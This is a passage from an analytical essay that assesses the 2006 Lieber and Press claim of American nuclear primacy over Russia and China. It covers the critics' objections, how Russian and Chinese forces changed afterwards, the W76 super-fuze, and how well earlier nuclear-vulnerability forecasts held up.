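| 20% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 40% | 1.1 | 35% |
| 50% | 4 | 2% |

Warheads would have to fail about twice as often as in the base case for even one silo to survive on average, so moderate changes to accuracy or reliability made little difference to the result.

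The United States could aim six warheads at each silo because Russia had so few silos left. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based missiles in 1990. If the United States had spread 2,890 warheads over all of them, about two per missile, a 20 percent failure rate would have left about 56 missiles intact. The United States had more warheads in 1990, but it also had more Soviet submarines and bombers to destroy.

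Podvig objected that Lieber and Press presented the shrinking Russian force as evidence of decay, although American forces had shrunk at a similar rate. Between 1990 and 2006 the United States went from 1,000 ICBMs to 500 and from 33 missile submarines to 14. Podvig was right that cuts don't prove decay, but Lieber and Press replied that the remaining American weapons were deadlier and had fewer targets to hit. If both sides halve their forces, the attacker still has as many warheads per silo as before, and any improvement in their accuracy gives it an advantage.

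### Failures that several warheads share

The figure of 0.02 depends on the six warheads failing independently. If each silo instead had a 1 percent chance of a single mistake that made every warhead aimed at it fail, such as a wrong position on the American target list, the expected number of surviving silos would rise to 2.6. The chance of destroying them all would fall from 98 percent to about 7 percent. More warheads would not help, because they would all be aimed at the same wrong position.

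A defect can also affect a whole type of missile, as guidance failures did with the Minuteman II in the 1960s. A planner can guard against this by assigning each silo warheads from several types. But if a defect disabled the type that supplied half the warheads, each silo would face three instead of six, and two silos would survive on average. Even a 5 percent chance of such a defect raises the overall chance that at least one silo survives from under 2 percent to about 6 percent.

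The whole attack can also fail at once. If there is a 1 percent chance that Russia launches all 258 of its silo missiles before the warheads land, the expected number of survivors is again about 2.6, even though almost none escape in the other 99 percent of cases. An attack that regularly misses two or three silos has about the same average, so the expected number of survivors is a poor guide for a president deciding whether to attack.

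These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody knows the true ones, because no country has ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, and peacetime tests of single missiles reveal little about what might go wrong with all of them. Lieber and Press varied the accuracy and reliability of American weapons, but this does not resolve the uncertainty, because their calculation still assumes that each warhead fails independently of the others.

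### Submarines in port and missiles in garrison

Podvig (2006) thought Lieber and Press had exaggerated Russia's decline. In *Open to question*, a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, he pointed out that only one of 15 test flights of Russia's new Topol-M missile had failed. Russia had also successfully fired missiles that had spent 25 years or more in silos, and its bombers had taken part in four major exercises in 2005. On his website he added that the failed submarine launches cited by Lieber and Press mostly involved old missiles that Russia was replacing or had converted for space launches.

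Most of this hardly affects the model. A missile destroyed in its silo is lost no matter how reliable it was, and Podvig himself wrote that neither Soviet nor Russian planners ever expected bombers to survive an attack. The model depends much more on whether any missiles were away from their bases when the American warheads arrived.

Podvig accepted that Russian submarine patrols had fallen sharply. He thought this mattered less than a similar decline in the US Navy would, because the two navies had different missions and the Russian fleet was doing well by its own modest standards. Lieber and Press replied, correctly, that submarines in port are vulnerable whatever the fleet's standards. But they wrote in a letter to the Financial Times that the submarines were "usually" in port, and the model requires all nine to be there. A single Delta-class submarine at sea would have carried 16 missiles.

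There was less solid evidence on how many mobile missiles were on patrol. Podvig had seen some evidence that no more than 25 percent, about 73 of the 291, were supposed to be in the field in peacetime. He thought the real share was probably lower by 2006 but saw no reason to assume it was zero. Lieber and Press agreed there was little solid evidence. They relied on interviews with a few experts, who believed that at times no mobile missiles were on patrol, and on an earlier remark by Bruce Blair that Russia struggled to disperse a single regiment of nine missiles.

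Blair's remark supports Lieber and Press's view that patrols were rare, but even one hidden regiment would leave nine surviving missiles, whereas none survive in the model. The United States would have to find them within minutes of their last move. Lieber and Press pointed out that Podvig, in a draft article, also modelled an American attack in which most mobile missiles were in garrison and the United States had located the rest. This shows that a critic found the scenario worth studying, but it is not evidence that American forces could find the missiles.

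The attacker could improve its chances by waiting for a day when no submarine was at sea and no regiment was in the field. It would have to recognise that day and have its own forces ready to strike before the day ended.

Lieber and Press noted that the garrison shelters had hinged doors through which a crew could fire a mobile missile without driving it out. Russia could therefore launch these missiles from their garrisons if it had enough warning and chose to act on it.

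### Warning time and the radar gap

In *Foreign Affairs*, Lieber and Press wrote that Russian leaders "probably would not know of the attack until the warheads detonated". They thought Russia's radar cover had a large gap to the east, through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire. Podvig called the scenario "simply impossible". He argued that missiles from the Pacific could not reach all the targets a first strike had to destroy, and that only missiles on carefully chosen paths would avoid detection.

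Lieber and Press conceded that new information about which way the radar at Mishelevka, in Siberia, faced might narrow the gap in Russian radar coverage. They suggested that submarines could attack targets east of Moscow while stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles attacked those in western Russia. They also posted diagrams of missile paths that appeared to pass through the gap.

Podvig wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that he could not reproduce these results. In his own simulations, the radars at Mishelevka and Pechora detected nearly every missile fired from the same places. He noticed that Lieber and Press had put the Pechora radar too far north and given it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, when he believed it covered 110. The only gap he found was a possible narrow corridor from the Arctic coast of Chukotka, in Russia's far north-east, to the missile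 base at Irkutsk.

Podvig calculated that even if the gap was as wide as Lieber and Press believed, the radar at Pushkino would detect a missile from the Pacific about 12 minutes before it hit the Dombarovskiy missile base. Russia had always had roughly the same warning of a missile fired from a submarine off Norway.

Podvig made the better case about the radars, because he identified specific differences in the data and Lieber and Press were still recalculating when they replied to him. By the end of March they were telling Financial Times readers that Russian leaders would have at most a few minutes of warning, which is a weaker claim than saying there would be no warning.

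But the 12 minutes would help Russia only if its leaders were willing to launch on warning. Lieber and Press noted that Podvig, in his draft article, had judged this very unlikely because Russian leaders did not trust their own warning system. If he was right, an attack that Russia saw coming might still destroy its missiles on the ground. However, an American president would have to rely on Russian leaders hesitating, which a military model cannot establish.

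Using bombers makes the attack harder to time. Wirtz pointed out in the exchange in Lantis and colleagues that the modelled attack would apparently last several days, since Lieber and Press suggested that American bombers might fly more than one sortie. Once the first warheads had exploded, Russia would no longer doubt the warning and would use any surviving weapons.

### Preparing the attack in secret

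The attack in the model needs far more warheads than the United States kept ready on an ordinary day. To ready enough of them, the United States would have to send extra submarines to sea and prepare its bombers without Russia noticing. Wirtz objected that Russia had ways of watching for this, including satellites and human sources.

In the silo calculation alone, fewer warheads would still destroy nearly every silo. With four warheads per silo instead of six, and the same 20 percent failure rate, about 0.4 silos would survive on average. But there would be much less room for error. If 30 percent of the warheads failed to destroy their silos, an average of two silos would survive.

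A bigger danger for the attacker is that Russia notices the preparations and puts its whole force on alert. That would invalidate several of the model's assumptions at once, just as a shared defect can disable several warheads. Giving each assumption its own probability and multiplying them would wrongly treat the assumptions as independent.

Lieber and Press acknowledged that the attack had to be a surprise. In the journal article, they wrote that an attack on an alerted Russian force "would still likely fail". They also cautioned that the model did not prove the United States had a usable first-strike option. But in their reply to Wirtz, they did not explain how the United States would keep its preparations secret.

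Wirtz wrote that if Lieber and Press had given Russia the same advantages, they would have found Russian nuclear primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. But those submarines carried enough warheads to devastate Russia. The real difference between the two countries was that the United States always had submarines on patrol and Russia did not. That supports Lieber and Press's claim that Russia was vulnerable on some days in peacetime, but it also means that Russia could remove much of the vulnerability by keeping one or two submarines at sea.

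### Did the United States want primacy?

Lieber and Press wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that for 50 years American planners had designed the nuclear arsenal to deter an attack and, if necessary, to win a nuclear war by striking first. The Pentagon replied that autumn in *Nuclear Exchange*, a set of letters in the same magazine, that the article contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity" that the department had to correct the record (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006).

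According to Podvig's account of the letters, Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, insisted that the United States did not deliberately give its weapons counterforce capabilities. Keith Payne tried to show that the United States had never publicly accepted a pre-emptive first strike as a legitimate option. Lieber and Press answered that the capability and the option could exist even if both men were right. Podvig, though one of their critics, agreed. He thought the original article would have been stronger if it had not presented the drive towards a first-strike capability as deliberate policy.

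Podvig suggested that the American weapons organisations, which had developed during the Cold War, kept building more accurate and stealthier weapons out of habit, because that was what they knew how to do. Sauer offered a similar explanation in Lantis and colleagues. In his example, Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, wanted to cut the arsenal drastically in 1993, but mid-level officials in his department failed to give him proposals for doing so. After Aspin resigned, his assistant Ashton Carter tried to continue the effort and was also defeated. Sauer added that a government seeking primacy would hardly have helped Russia protect its nuclear weapons complex or offered to work with it on missile defence.

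Lantis, by contrast, saw a deliberate policy of the George W. Bush administration, which had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and begun building a national missile defence. Lieber and Press thought the policy was much older than Bush. They argued that every administration since the 1960s had approved better counterforce weapons, and that the supposedly irrational size of the Cold War arsenals made sense if one of their purposes was to destroy thousands of enemy weapons.

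The long record supports Lieber and Press on the general direction of policy, but Sauer's example is good evidence that the policy could continue after the Cold War without a fresh decision. American intent does not change the model's result, since a warhead is equally dangerous to a silo whatever its designers intended. It does affect how Russia might interpret the evidence, though a Russian planner would have been unwise to depend on intentions that a later president could change.

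### The reaction in Moscow

The *Foreign Affairs* article caused a stir in Russia. Podvig wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that commentators there called Lieber and Press irresponsible, incompetent or worse, and treated the article as part of an American plot to intimidate Russia. A leaked cable from U.S. Embassy Moscow (2006) gives examples. Leonid Ivashov, a former Defence Ministry official, called the article "a political means of putting pressure on Russia". Under the heading "Dismay", the embassy reported the reaction of Alexei Arbatov, a former parliamentary defence specialist who also contributed to the exchange in *Foreign Affairs*.

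Vladimir Dvorkin, another former Defence Ministry official, was more measured. He told the press that the article exaggerated Russia's inability to maintain nuclear deterrence but was more accurate in describing a general decline. His judgement is useful because he had little reason to flatter either side, and it roughly matches the outcome of the technical debate with Podvig.

Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister, argued in the Financial Times that publishing such claims was dangerous because it would encourage Russia to spend more on nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press replied that he had not rebutted any of their main claims and was blaming the messenger. A reader, William Stormont, wrote to the newspaper that Russian leaders did not need American academics to tell them about their military decline, since the loss of the submarine Kursk had made it obvious.

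### Would an almost perfect strike be worth trying?

Even a successful attack would kill an enormous number of people. Wirtz cited an earlier study estimating that the immediate effects of an American attack on Soviet strategic forces with 4,108 warheads would kill or injure between 25 and 54 million people. Since the attack Lieber and Press modeled used fewer warheads on fewer targets, he expected casualties near the lower figure.

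Wirtz also thought that the United States would use up almost its entire arsenal and fall behind Britain, France, China or even Israel. Lieber and Press disagreed, calculating that more than 350 deployed warheads would remain available immediately, and more than 1,000 within days. On their figures, the United States would still be the strongest nuclear power by a wide margin.

Sauer doubted that the United States would ever use nuclear weapons again, because of a strong moral taboo. He recalled that when Dick Cheney asked Colin Powell about nuclear options before the 1991 Gulf War, Powell refused even to consider them. Lieber and Press answered that scholars of the taboo describe it as making nuclear use less likely, not impossible, and have never measured by how much. They also pointed out that the United States had broken its taboo against torture after the attacks of September 2001. A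 taboo may well restrain an American president, but Russia could not safely rely on it for its defence.

Podvig agreed with Sauer and Wirtz that even a small chance of retaliation deters. He wrote that Soviet planners in the early 1980s required guaranteed delivery of 200 warheads in retaliation, but that by 2006 a chance of delivering something was "quite enough". Lieber and Press's main counterexample from the nuclear age was the American war plan of the 1950s, which in their account changed only when American leaders came to expect that surviving Soviet weapons would destroy several American cities.

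Their example shows that the fear of losing one city may not always be enough. But the Russian weapons most likely to survive could do much more damage. One SS-18, a heavy missile that Russia still kept in some silos, could carry ten warheads, and a submarine at sea could carry more. A president who applied the standard of the 1950s would therefore still have to worry about missing a single silo. A lone mobile missile with one warhead is a weaker deterrent, especially if the United States has a missile defence. Lieber and Press argued that even a modest defence might cope with the few warheads left after a first strike, though it would have to work the first time it was used in a nuclear war.

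Press, writing on Podvig's site, accepted that a surprise attack outside a crisis was extremely unlikely. He worried more about how the vulnerability of nuclear forces might affect a crisis, especially one between the United States and China over Taiwan. American conventional attacks on Chinese radars and command posts could look like preparations for a nuclear strike, so China might disperse and fuel its missiles. The United States might then strike first, mistaking those precautions for preparations to attack. This danger can arise if Chinese leaders fear for their missiles and American leaders think they could destroy most of them, even if the model is wrong about some silos.

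Press said he and Lieber had written the article to get Americans to debate particular weapons programmes. One was a new fuze that would make the most common submarine warhead more effective against silos by letting it explode at ground level. Another would move powerful warheads from the retired MX missile to Minuteman. He thought the drawbacks of such improvements probably outweighed the benefits for anyone who, like him, favoured a more restrained foreign policy. He expected Russia's actual response to be fairly restrained and China's to be much more vigorous.

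## What happened to Russian, Chinese and American forces after 2006

Press was broadly right about how Russia and China would respond. Russia has about 40 percent fewer ICBMs than it had in 2006. China had 18 ICBMs that could reach the United States then and now has 475 launchers for such missiles, although many may still be empty. But when Lieber and Press predicted primacy, they had also counted on China's arsenal growing slowly, so the vigorous response Press expected from China would undermine their forecast.

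The most detailed public figures come from the Nuclear Notebooks, estimates that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists base on satellite images, official statements and treaty data. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that confidence in their estimates will decline. Russia has released no data since September 2022 under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) had even less information for *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, because China's government has never disclosed the size of its arsenal.

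| Prediction in 2006 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia could have as few as 150 land-based missiles | 2010 | Wrong. Russia still has 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs in 2026. |
| Russia's missile submarines fall from 9 to 8 | After 2006 | Wrong in the long run. Russia has 13. |
| China adds slowly to its 18 ICBMs | After 2006 | Wrong. China has 475 launchers, most of them in silos begun since 2020. |
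| China is unlikely to match an intelligence forecast of up to 100 ICBMs | 2020 | Probably wrong. By 2026 China had 155 launchers even without its three new silo fields. |
| Trident's CEP improves from 90 to 12 metres | After 2006 | Unconfirmed. The US Navy has not announced such accuracy. |
| A new fuze makes submarine warheads deadlier to silos | After 2006 | Right. |
| American missile defence grows | After 2006 | Right, but it remains small compared with Russian and Chinese forces. |
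| American primacy lasts "a decade or more" | 2016 or later | Impossible to test. It is plausible for China and doubtful for Russia. |

### Fewer Russian missiles, more submarines

Russia did retire most of its Soviet missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Russia has only 52 left, along with 68 of the newer Topol-M. If it had built nothing else, it would now have 120 ICBMs, fewer than Lieber and Press's lowest figure. But in 2010 it began deploying the Yars, which carries up to three warheads, and it now has 204.

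The forecast therefore missed Russia's ability to build replacements, and its date was too early. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's ICBM force has been shrinking for three decades and that Russia replaces old missiles with fewer new ones. The force still has 324 missiles, so it is very unlikely to have had only 150 in 2010.

Of the 324 missiles, 198 are on mobile launchers, down from 291 in 2006. The older mobile missiles carried one warhead each, so the smaller force can deliver nearly twice as many warheads, up to 558. If one regiment of nine Yars launchers survived an attack, it could retaliate with up to 27 warheads.

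It is still unclear how often these launchers leave their garrisons. At least five mobile divisions have a laser called Peresvet. The Russian government says it is for "covering up their maneuvering operations", possibly by blinding spy satellites. This suggests Russia takes the danger of being tracked seriously. But garrison construction has fallen behind, and Kristensen and colleagues report that entire brigades are parked on temporary concrete, where they are easily visible to satellites.

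Russia's missile submarine fleet consists of five old Delta IVs and eight newer Boreis, with four more Boreis under construction. Two boats are usually in maintenance. Each of the others carries 16 missiles with a combined total of about 64 warheads, so an attack that destroyed every other Russian nuclear weapon would still fail to disarm Russia if a single boat on patrol survived.

Russia does not publish its patrol schedule. Japan's navy spotted a Borei in the La Perouse Strait in September 2025, but such sightings reveal little about how many boats are at sea on an ordinary day. A fleet of 13 can keep one boat on patrol more easily than a fleet of nine. Continuous patrols matter more than fleet size, though, because the attack modeled in 2006 required only one day with every boat in port.

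Russia has also rebuilt much of its early-warning network with a new type of radar, the Voronezh. One stands at Mishelevka, the site of an older radar whose direction Podvig had disputed with Lieber and Press. The new radars make an undetected attack from the Pacific much less plausible, although doubts about Russian warning remain. The Los Alamos Study Group, an American organisation that follows nuclear weapons policy, lists a 2022 paper by the physicist Theodore Postol on "technical shortfalls" in the Russian system.

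In 2024 Ukraine attacked some of Russia's warning radars with drones, which showed that they are exposed. Postol called this "the dumbest thing Ukraine can do". The radars are large, fixed and easy to find, so an attacker could reopen a gap in coverage that took years to close. Russia would then have less time to respond to a real attack and less evidence to help it dismiss a false alarm.

### Drones at the bomber bases

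On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked five Russian air bases with drones in an operation called Spiderweb. Satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers, four at Olenegorsk and three at Belaya. Kristensen and colleagues now count about 60 active bombers, so the attack destroyed roughly a tenth of Russia's long-range bomber force.

The operation barely affected Russia's second-strike capability. The bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and Russian planners had never expected them to survive a nuclear attack. But the operation undermines the assumption that only a nuclear strike, or a very advanced military, can destroy strategic weapons deep inside Russia. Mobile launchers in their garrisons and submarines at the dock are also fairly vulnerable. Russia reportedly put up anti-drone nets at the Rybachy submarine base in 2025.

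Russia then moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the Far East, and scattered its faster Tu-160s. The Tu-95s are harder for Ukraine to attack at that distance, but gathering so many bombers at one base makes them easier to destroy with a nuclear missile.

Russia's official policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy damages military infrastructure that its nuclear forces need to respond. Yet it did not use them after Ukraine attacked the radars and the bombers. An enemy may therefore be able to wear down part of a nuclear force with conventional weapons, much as the US Navy planned to do with Soviet submarines in the 1980s. But Ukraine had attacked only a small part of the Russian force, and Russia might respond very differently to losses that threatened its ability to retaliate.

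### China's silo fields and mobile missiles

Lieber and Press had good reason to doubt forecasts of a large Chinese build-up. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Around the time of the primacy thesis, the Federation of American Scientists estimated the stockpile at about 200 warheads and called past American projections "highly inflated and inaccurate".

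Then China began to build much faster. Since March 2020 it has been building 320 silos in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for its older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China now has about 620 warheads. Lieber and Press have also changed their view of China. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press 2023), they wrote that China was on track to go from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years.

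It is not clear how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. By early 2024, American intelligence had reportedly concluded that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs.

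Even empty silos complicate an attack, because an attacker who doesn't know which ones hold missiles has to target them all. China will have 368 ICBM silos, including those for the DF-5, when construction is finished. Aiming six warheads at each, the low end of the 2006 model, would require 2,208. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, 1,370 of them on ICBMs and submarines, according to UNDEF's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an Argentine defence university's summary of the American Notebook. Aiming three at each silo would use 1,104 of those 1,370. If each warhead had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, about three silos would survive.

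The United States could respond by deploying more of the roughly 1,930 warheads it keeps in reserve, since New START no longer limits it. But the attack would still have to destroy China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers. Their missiles use solid fuel, so they do not need the two hours of fuelling that made the Chinese force of 2006 an easy target. Many of the launchers can also hide in mountain tunnels. Kristensen and colleagues therefore believe that even a large nuclear power could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

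This argument is strong once China has put its forces on alert, but weaker on an ordinary day. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, though this figure is very uncertain. A surprise attack could target the storage sites as well as the launchers. Kristensen and colleagues answer that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of tension, in which China could arm its missiles. That is likely, but China's security would then depend on its leaders recognising the danger in time and being willing to hand over the warheads. Recent purges of the missile force's commanders may have made those leaders more reluctant to do so.

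China's submarines are less secure than its land-based missiles. It has six Type 094 submarines, and Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the original version is about a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian and American missile submarines. The Pentagon says the Type 094s began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021, but satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard, so none was at sea. In a war China would probably keep them in protected waters near its coast. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and could reach only its north-western part from the Bohai Sea, further north.

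China is also working on being able to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack arrives. It had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and the Pentagon reports that it has practised launching on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the battalion practised launching on the spot instead of moving. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such training may only prepare units to fire quickly in a crisis, and does not prove that China has adopted launch on warning.

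The prediction that American nuclear primacy would last a decade or more is more plausible for China than for Russia. China deployed a longer-range mobile missile, the DF-31A, in 2007, but its force stayed small for years. For part of that decade, the United States might have had a fair chance of destroying the whole force if it could find the mobile launchers, though no public evidence shows whether it could.

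### How the new fuze works

The main American improvement since 2006 is a new fuze for the W76, the most common warhead on Trident submarine missiles. It sits in the tip of the cone-shaped vehicle that carries the warhead, measures altitude and sets off the explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Small fuze big effect*, the aim is to detonate the warhead at the height that puts the most pressure on the target. An ordinary fuze uses a height that planners choose in advance, while the new one adjusts the height in flight to compensate for error in the missile's path.

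Setting the warhead off above the ground helps because it comes down at a slant. By the standard formula, a 100-kiloton warhead has to explode within about 180 metres of a silo that can survive 2,000 psi to destroy it. A warhead descending at 45 degrees and landing 240 metres beyond the silo would be too far away if it exploded on the ground. But on the way down it passes within 170 metres of the silo, at a height of 120 metres. If a fuze sets it off there, the warhead destroys the silo, assuming the lethal zone is a simple dome.

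The fuze cannot correct the error when a warhead falls well short, because the warhead hits the ground before it reaches the silo. A planner can reduce that problem by aiming slightly beyond the silo, so that the fuze can correct more of the errors. The fuze can also do little about large sideways errors, and it doesn't help if the missile fails.

*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that the new fuze had increased the killing power of American ballistic missiles by a factor of roughly three. This means that one new warhead is about as likely to destroy a silo as three old ones aimed at it, not that one warhead can destroy three silos. If an old warhead had a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, for example, three would have an 87.5 percent chance, and one new warhead would have about the same.

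The improvement also meant that all American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, compared with only about 20 percent a decade earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*. The United States also plans a fuze of this kind for the Minuteman III, at a cost of $2.5 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

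The fuze achieves some of what better accuracy would have done. By the standard formula, a working 100-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 90 metres has a 77 percent chance of destroying a very strong silo, hardened to 5,000 psi. With a CEP of 12 metres, the chance would be almost 100 percent, and missile failures would be the only real limit. Lieber and Press may have been largely right about the threat to silos even if they were wrong about Trident's accuracy.

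Against Russia, though, the fuze improves the attack on silos, which was already the strongest part of the strike. Almost no silos survived in the 2006 model, and Russia now has only about half as many. Its best chance of retaliating is with submarines at sea and mobile launchers in the field, which a better fuze does not help to find. The fuze matters more against China's hundreds of new silos, because the United States cannot aim six warheads at each.

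Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol worried mainly that Russia and other countries would increasingly see American submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst. This could happen even if the United States cannot disarm those countries, because a government that expects to lose its silos has a reason to launch the missiles in them early.

### Missile defence after 2006

Lieber and Press expected missile defence to intercept the few warheads left after a first strike. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, several times as many as in 2006. They are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Even if every interceptor hit its target, they could not stop all the warheads from a single Borei submarine.

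American interceptors might matter more against a handful of surviving Chinese missiles. On paper, the system could intercept all the missiles from a brigade with 12 single-warhead missiles, although decoys and interceptor failures could easily change the result. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, later named Golden Dome, that would also protect against Russian and Chinese missiles. If it worked, it would reduce the number of weapons an American first strike had to destroy, but Russian and Chinese planners have to start preparing long before anyone knows whether it works.

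### Lieber and Press's later argument

Lieber and Press broadened their 2006 claim in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), arguing that better accuracy and sensors were putting nuclear forces in general at greater risk. Their summary of the argument gave no date by which a particular country would lose its second-strike capability, which makes the claim easier to defend but much harder to check.

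Lieber and Press's advice also became more hawkish. Press had been wary of better counterforce weapons in 2006, but in a 2017 article he and Lieber recommended that the United States improve them and avoid reducing its arsenal. The article later became a chapter of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*.

In *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines. They therefore doubted that a new era of counterforce had arrived for the United States. Von Hippel likewise describes American submarines at sea as survivable. Their survivability is a good reason to reject a claim that covers all nuclear countries, but it is weak evidence about China's submarines, which are noisier and sometimes all in port.

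Other critics accept that a force may be vulnerable but think it will deter anyway. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says optimists in the debate often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Sauer and Wirtz made much the same argument in reply to the 2006 thesis.

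China's build-up supports one part of the 2017 argument and weakens another. Chinese leaders evidently did not think that a small arsenal would remain adequate forever, contrary to what a strong version of the nuclear revolution theory would imply. But their remedy was an old one: they built more missiles and put them in more places. Better sensors do little to help an attacker who can already see 320 silos but does not have enough warheads to be sure of destroying them all.

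### What Russia and China would have built anyway

Much of Russia's programme began before the primacy thesis. Russia laid down the first Borei submarine in 1996 and put the first Topol-M missile into a silo in 1997. It also had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles to remain a major nuclear power. Kristensen and colleagues list several motives besides fear of American weapons, including prestige, parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Russia would probably have built new missiles and submarines even if the United States had never improved its fuze.

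The influence of American missile defence on Russian forces is easier to see. Russian leaders have long believed that it could one day threaten their ability to retaliate. In 2019 Russia began deploying Avangard, a hypersonic glider that would be hard to intercept because its path is difficult to predict. It is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik. Avoiding missile defences is the most obvious military reason for these weapons, because Russia can already reach the United States with ordinary missiles.

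Yet Russia's behaviour doesn't suggest that it expects an American first strike soon. It has so far said it will keep to the New START limits, although it could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. Sarmat, a new heavy missile for its silos, was due in 2018, but none was on duty in March 2026. Adherence to the limits and the missile delay may partly reflect a shortage of money and industrial capacity, especially during the war in Ukraine. But a government that thought its deterrent was about to fail would probably have given higher priority to strengthening its nuclear forces.

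Work on China's mobile missiles also began before the thesis. The DF-31 entered service in 2006 after years of development, and China had started on the larger DF-41 in the late 1990s. Von Hippel attributes both China's and Russia's shift to mobile launchers to the MX and Trident II. If he is right, American weapons from the end of the Cold War influenced China.

Kristensen and colleagues think China probably had several reasons for building the silo fields, including American missile defence, improvements in Russian and Indian forces, protection against a first strike, and the wish to be a world-class military power. The location of the fields suggests that China had the United States in mind, because they lie deeper inland than almost all its other ICBM bases and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. China's July 2021 test of a glider that flew around the world suggests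 the same, because that route could avoid American defences.

The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the silo fields, so nobody outside it can say how much each reason mattered. American capabilities explain the fields' remote location and China's interest in early warning well, but they explain the size and timing of the build-up less completely, since China began digging 14 years after Lieber and Press published their forecast and about 30 years after Trident II entered service.

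## Scoring the forecasts and working out a base rate

Lieber and Press were right about the American fuze and wrong about the Chinese arsenal, and the older forecasts were similarly mixed. Scoring each one simply as right or wrong would leave out most of what happened. The scoring rules need to come before the results, because anyone who already knows how a forecast turned out can easily pick a test that makes it look clever or foolish.

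### What counts as a success

Each forecast should be scored on the capability the forecaster claimed. Nitze claimed that American silos would become vulnerable, so the survival of American submarines doesn't refute him. But a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, needs one outcome that applies to every case. The most useful outcome is the loss of a second-strike capability. A side has lost it if, on at least some ordinary days, an attacker could have destroyed so much of its force that it could not retaliate with devastating effect. This is a little looser than Lieber and Press's literal standard of destroying every weapon.

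Timing needs a separate score. Topol took eight years from the start of development to deployment, so a forecast that is off by two or three years can still help a government plan, while one that is off by ten may lead it to buy the wrong weapons. Political effect needs its own score too, because a country might gain leverage from an advantage that exists only in its rival's estimates.

| | Window of vulnerability | Soviet fears for submarines | Primacy thesis of 2006 |
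|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 percent of American silo missiles | The US Navy could hunt down Soviet missile submarines | The United States could disarm Russia or China |
| Date | Early to mid-1980s | A present danger from the 1970s, with no deadline | Soon after 2006, for a decade or more |
| Capability | Partly right about the silos, wrong if applied to the whole force | Right for the Yankees, partly right for the Deltas, wrong for the whole force | Doubtful for Russia, plausible for China for some years |
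| Timing | About ten years early | Right for the Yankees | Wrong for Russia, untestable for China |
| Political effect | Large American spending, no clear Soviet gain | More Soviet effort to protect submarines, no clear American gain | Alarm in Moscow, no clear American gain |
| Main error | Wrong data | Correct threat met by a response | Snapshot treated as a trend |

The last row is a simplification. Soviet engineers began work on the longer-range submarine missile before American tracking was at its most threatening, so part of the response came before the threat. The 2006 thesis treated Russia's decline as a trend, but in China's case the main surprise was a build-up that may have been partly a response to American weapons.

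A fair score also depends on what forecasters could have known at the time. American analysts had no access to the Soviet accuracy figures that Podvig later found. But Chelimsky (1993), who had led a study of American nuclear forces for the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a Senate committee in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* that the window of vulnerability was overstated in three ways. Two were objections that critics had made publicly in the 1970s, without secret data, about the surviving submarines and bombers and the chance of a quick launch. The third was that the warnings relied on only the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, yield and reliability. Likewise, forecasters in 2006 could have known that Russia was building Borei submarines and Topol-M missiles, but not that China would start digging hundreds of silos in 2020.

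### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and the first two Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. That November the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts often called the Gaither committee, told President Eisenhower that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The panel worried most about the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), on which American retaliation then depended. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, warned that by 1959 SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs" to a Soviet ICBM attack.

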